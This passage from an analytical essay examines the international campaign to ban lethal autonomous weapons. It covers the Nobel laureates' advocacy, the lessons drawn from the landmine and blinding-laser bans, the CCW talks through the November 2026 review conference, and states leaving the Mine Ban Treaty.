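The organisers of the May talks had invited eighteen experts to speak, all of them men. Reporters noticed during the meeting, and Vice published *None of the UN Experts Debating Killer Robots Are Women*. Williams protested in *Foreign Policy* on 11 June, in an article that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reprinted. Norway had been the only government to object officially, she wrote, citing a Security Council resolution that urges states to include more women in decisions on peace and security. Privately, men from the campaign had heard that "there were no suitable women to fill the slots".

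This was untrue, since Bonnie Docherty, who wrote *Losing Humanity*, was in the room. After three lawyers on one panel all said that autonomous weapons were not inherently illegal, she had to point out from the floor that other legal experts disagreed. Human Rights Watch gave a different explanation for the line-up, that CCW members had sent the chair too few suggestions.

Williams did not mention that two of the eighteen, Sharkey and Peter Asaro, came from the campaign. Afterwards, Article 36, a member of the campaign, began a list of men who promised not to speak on all-male panels, and more than three dozen signed within days. Other members compiled lists of women whom governments could invite.

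### Later statements by Williams and other laureates

Williams returned to Geneva for the next CCW talks in April 2015. She wrote an article for delegates in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Meeting of Experts 2015* (2015), titled *Killer robots are not "inevitable"*, a point she had made to Arkin a year earlier.

That spring she also joined Gbowee and Maguire at a women's peace conference in The Hague. In Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, she said that the women laureates had agreed to use "whatever prestige and influence and power" the prize gave them. She also claimed that the campaign had forced the world's governments to meet in Geneva within nine months of its launch. In fact, governments agreed to the talks after seven months and met after thirteen. "Forced" is also too strong, since any CCW member could have refused, although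 the campaign deserves much of the credit for bringing the subject to governments' attention. Forty-four states spoke publicly about autonomous weapons for the first time in 2013.

In her 2016 interview with Mitra, she put more weight on the technology. If two countries each programmed a swarm of autonomous aircraft and kept the programs secret, she said, there was "absolutely no way to predict" what would happen when the swarms met. An enemy might also hack a swarm and redirect it. She could now cite 3,100 artificial intelligence researchers who had signed a letter calling for a ban, and their support counts for more than the laureates' on a technical question like this.

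In a 2021 interview with a German peace group that Common Dreams reported, she named killer robots and the modernisation of nuclear weapons as the biggest threats to peace. In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's physics prize for his work on neural networks, warned in his Nobel banquet speech in Stockholm of lethal weapons that decide for themselves whom to kill.

The Nobel Women's Initiative has been working on other conflicts. In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, five of its laureates, including Williams, issued *Nobel laureates call for an end to war posturing* (2022). The twelve press releases it lists for February to October 2026 cover subjects such as political prisoners in Iran, women's rights in Afghanistan and the wars in Ukraine and Yemen, and none mentions autonomous weapons in its title. Human Rights Watch has continued to call for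 a ban, most recently in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published on 12 November, the week before CCW members met in Geneva.

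## Has the landmine model worked for autonomous weapons?

The landmine model has not yet worked for autonomous weapons. Campaigners have won over most governments, as they did with landmines. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots, the coalition launched in 2013, counted 130 countries in favour of legally binding rules (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026). But the landmine campaign went from its launch to a signed treaty in five years, whereas states have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW for twelve years without opening negotiations.

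Two German political scientists foresaw the difficulty of applying the landmine model to autonomous weapons. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) compared the campaign with those that had won bans on landmines and blinding lasers, and concluded that it had copied them too closely. Rosert and Sauer objected to the campaign's methods, but both wanted binding rules, and Sauer belonged to ICRAC, one of the campaign's founding members.

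### What autonomous weapons lack

Rosert and Sauer looked at how campaigners describe a weapon, whom they recruit and put under pressure, and which forum they choose. The killer robots campaign recruited as well as its predecessors had, and by May 2020 it had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. Its description of the weapon and its choice of forum suited autonomous weapons less well.

Landmine campaigners showed photographs of people who had lost limbs and published figures from field hospitals. Lasers had blinded few people, but anyone can imagine losing their sight. Autonomous weapons cause no distinctive injury, because a bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer program aimed it.

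A mine is also easy to recognise, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon and that operators may use for only part of a mission. An autonomous drone may look like a piloted one from the outside. In its *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW's group of governmental experts on LAWS provisionally agreed on a description close to the one campaigners use. So diplomats can define these weapons, but they can't treat everything that fits the definition as equally bad. Missile defences have engaged targets automatically for decades, and a ban on the whole class might cover them too.

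"Killer robots" is as simple a message as "mines maim civilians", and the press likes it, but Rosert and Sauer thought it made the problem sound like science fiction and helped opponents call the talks premature. In the 1970s, diplomats had likewise treated blinding lasers as future weapons and worried about napalm instead.

Canada led the states that wanted to ban landmines, and Norway did the same for cluster bombs. By 2020, no government had taken that role on killer robots. Only 30 CCW members supported a ban, most of them from the Global South, and Austria was the only one from the European Union.

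The largest difference may be military value. Landmine campaigners could cite studies finding that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars, so armies lost little by giving them up. Autonomous weapons need fewer operators, can fight without a radio link that an enemy could jam, and react without waiting for a human command, so the countries best placed to build them would give up a great deal under a ban.

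Those countries also have a veto in the CCW. In the Ottawa Process, states could decide by a two-thirds majority, and only governments that supported a ban had a vote.

### The blinding laser precedent

CCW members can agree on a ban even though each holds a veto. They banned blinding lasers by consensus in October 1995, the only weapon they have banned outright. About thirty militaries had taken an interest in lasers, which can destroy a tank's sensors and its crew's eyes. Sweden and Switzerland decided to pursue a ban in 1986. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and tried to persuade governments with medical and legal evidence instead of shaming them in public. The United States first opposed a ban, then adopted a policy of not using such weapons and became a leading supporter of the ban.

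The ban on blinding lasers was narrow. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, but the United States and Britain succeeded in limiting the ban to weapons designed to blind permanently. Armies kept the lasers they used for measuring distances and guiding bombs. The precedent therefore shows that great powers will accept an early ban by consensus when they have to give up little, but a ban on autonomy in weapons would require them to give up more.

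Rosert and Sauer acknowledged that comparing three cases could not show which features mattered most. Events since 2020 provide a little more evidence. Diplomats now have a working definition and far more governments support a treaty, yet the talks have still failed, which suggests that the weapons' military value and the veto are the main obstacles.

### From a ban to rules on human control

Rosert and Sauer proposed three changes. Campaigners should argue mainly from human dignity, an argument that better technology would not weaken. They should ask for a legal duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a class of weapon. They should also stay in the CCW but press it to decide by majority vote, which its founding treaty arguably allows.

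Campaigners had already begun to make the first two changes. Human Rights Watch had argued from dignity in 2014, and in 2019 the coalition proposed a duty of human control in a paper on what a treaty should contain. In 2013 the coalition had demanded a comprehensive ban on fully autonomous weapons. By 2022, when Human Rights Watch published *An Agenda for Action*, the demand was that states prohibit weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate all other autonomous weapons so that people stay in control. These rules could allow a system that shoots down missiles but would prohibit an autonomous drone that targets people.

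The new demand is more sensible than the old one and probably easier for governments to support. The 130 countries now in favour of a binding instrument are not directly comparable with the 30 that backed a ban in 2020, because an instrument could mean much less than a ban. This is also the new demand's weakness, since a minister can claim to support human control and then argue about what it means, which the single demand for a landmine ban did not allow. In its 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots complained that the experts' text did not deal with weapons that target people, and insisted that states must prohibit them.

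### The 2022 proposal to negotiate elsewhere

Human Rights Watch disagreed with Rosert and Sauer about the choice of forum. It thought campaigners should follow the landmine model more closely by leaving the CCW.

Landmine campaigners left the CCW after one failed review conference, in 1996, and had a treaty text sixteen months later. Autonomous weapons have now been through three review conferences. The comparison slightly favours the landmine campaigners, because the CCW had had a weak protocol on mines since 1980 and governments had seen it fail. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records that the first of the three, in 2016, set up the expert group. States asked the group only to discuss the subject and report back. In 2021 most members wanted a binding instrument, but Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed one. The conference told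 the experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (quoted in United Nations, 2022).

The talks went worse the next year. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine had kept its delegates from travelling. The experts lost two of their five days as a result. In July, Russia and India tried to stop non-governmental organisations from commenting on the draft report. The United States and other countries defended the organisations' right to speak.

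Human Rights Watch set four conditions for a better process. All participants should want new law, so that nobody joins to obstruct, and they should decide by majority vote. They should also set a clear and ambitious deadline and admit a wide range of states, international bodies and campaign groups. Human Rights Watch offered three models: the independent negotiations on landmines, those on cluster bombs, and the nuclear weapons ban that the General Assembly initiated and states agreed in 2017.

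Each of those processes quickly produced a strong treaty. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, and the first condition almost guarantees the same result for autonomous weapons, because the states that reject new law are the ones developing them. Rosert and Sauer also objected that it was too early to leave with so few supporters and no leading state. The history they recount weakens this objection, because only 25 states had backed a declaration on cluster bombs when Norway invited governments to Oslo, and that process still produced a treaty.

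No government made a similar offer on killer robots in 2022, and states carried on in the CCW. According to the United Nations (2025), in 2023 they asked the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), more than 70 states had taken that position a year later.

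The opponents were isolated in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2025 it adopted Resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it. But the resolution is not binding, and voting for it does not commit a government to signing a treaty.

### The November 2026 conference

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory committee (United Nations, 2026). The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. The ICRC wanted binding rules within a year.

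Russia held up the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). It had done much the same in November 2024, and members had to hold their whole annual meeting informally, according to Varella's *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). Imogen Foulkes of NPR (2026) reports that the United States then proposed spending five years discussing voluntary guidelines.

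Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Early in the week a clear majority supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was then weakened. By Thursday evening delegates had bracketed all its operative parts as disputed. By Friday night "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

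Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of his account comes from delegates talking in corridors. But the conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, confirmed the main point in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". The work is to take two years.

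Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). States had agreed to elaborate only "possible measures" in 2021 and to formulate only "elements" in 2023, so an instrument is a step forward. But Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing", which is the better description, since states have not agreed that the instrument will be binding and any one of them can still block it in 2028.

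Afterwards the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the risks of artificial intelligence, published *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). It called for taking the issue elsewhere, as Human Rights Watch had four years earlier.

States could also negotiate a new protocol within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8, a state can propose one in writing, and if a majority of members (65 or more) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all countries. Sixty-six members have said they are ready to negotiate on the experts' text, although some of them may not want to use this procedure against Russia and the United States. The procedure also might not remove the veto, because Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which states agreed by consensus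 in 1980.

### Why Russia and the United States object

Neither country says machines should kill without human control. At the CCW in July 2022 both argued, along with India, that autonomous weapons can reduce civilian casualties and keep people in control. Russia called the discussion of risks "emotional" and said a machine can't panic, and Cuba replied that human panic might be a good thing.

American officials have also worried that software could mislead the person who decides to fire. Breaking Defense (2023) gives the examples of software that mistakes civilians for terrorists or a scientific rocket for a nuclear attack. A ban on weapons that act without people would not address this danger.

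Russia presents itself as a defender of the CCW. Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, told a General Assembly committee that his country had an "unwavering commitment" to the convention. He wanted to strengthen it by adding members and having them carry out the existing protocols in good faith. In Geneva a year later, Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

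The point about civilian casualties is a reason to allow precise weapons under human supervision, but not weapons that nobody can control. Campaigners now accept supervised weapons that do not target people. Competition probably explains more of the resistance to a ban. ABC News reports that Russia, the United States and other leading developers want fewer limits on building these weapons.

### Can a ban still be preemptive?

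Strictly speaking, it is too late to ban autonomous weapons before they exist. Rosert and Sauer pointed out in 2020 that the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until it finds a radar and then dives into it, already selected and attacked targets by itself. In 2014 the laureates had cited experts who said such weapons were decades away.

It is harder to say how widely autonomous weapons have been used since. Stop Killer Robots wrote in August 2026 that armies were deploying them on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. ABC News is more cautious, reporting activists' claims that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few places, but no widespread rollout. According to Foulkes, people still control the drones that are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, though from very far away. These drones are not killer robots by the campaign's definition, but they show how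 fast a cheap weapon can spread. The UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones, and letting such a drone choose its own targets may take little more than new software.

Some laser weapons had reached the battlefield before 1995, so the laser ban was not perfectly preemptive either. But states acted before armies depended on these weapons. States could still do the same for autonomous weapons that target people, though probably not for long. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already easy to buy or build, even for criminal groups.

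### States leaving the Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty began to lose members while campaigners were pressing for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving it, because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and they wanted their forces free to use any weapon they might need. Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any European Union country, followed in April. All five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. The governments promised to keep obeying the laws of war and to protect civilians.

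Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty. It argued that Russia was using mines on a massive scale and that Ukraine could not accept a limit its invader ignored.

Campaigners answered that soldiers and children alike can set off mines, and that most of the people mines injure over the following decades are citizens of the country that laid them. The law also supported their case against Ukraine. Members promise never to use mines "under any circumstances", and the treaty has no procedure for suspending it. A member that gives notice of withdrawal during a war remains bound until the war ends.

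The legal answer is sound, but it doesn't address the five governments' fear of facing Russia without a weapon that Russia has. A killer robots treaty negotiated without Russia would raise a stronger version of the same fear, because autonomous weapons are more useful to an army than mines. Ukraine would have to decide whether to give up autonomous drones while using them against Russia, which would keep its own.
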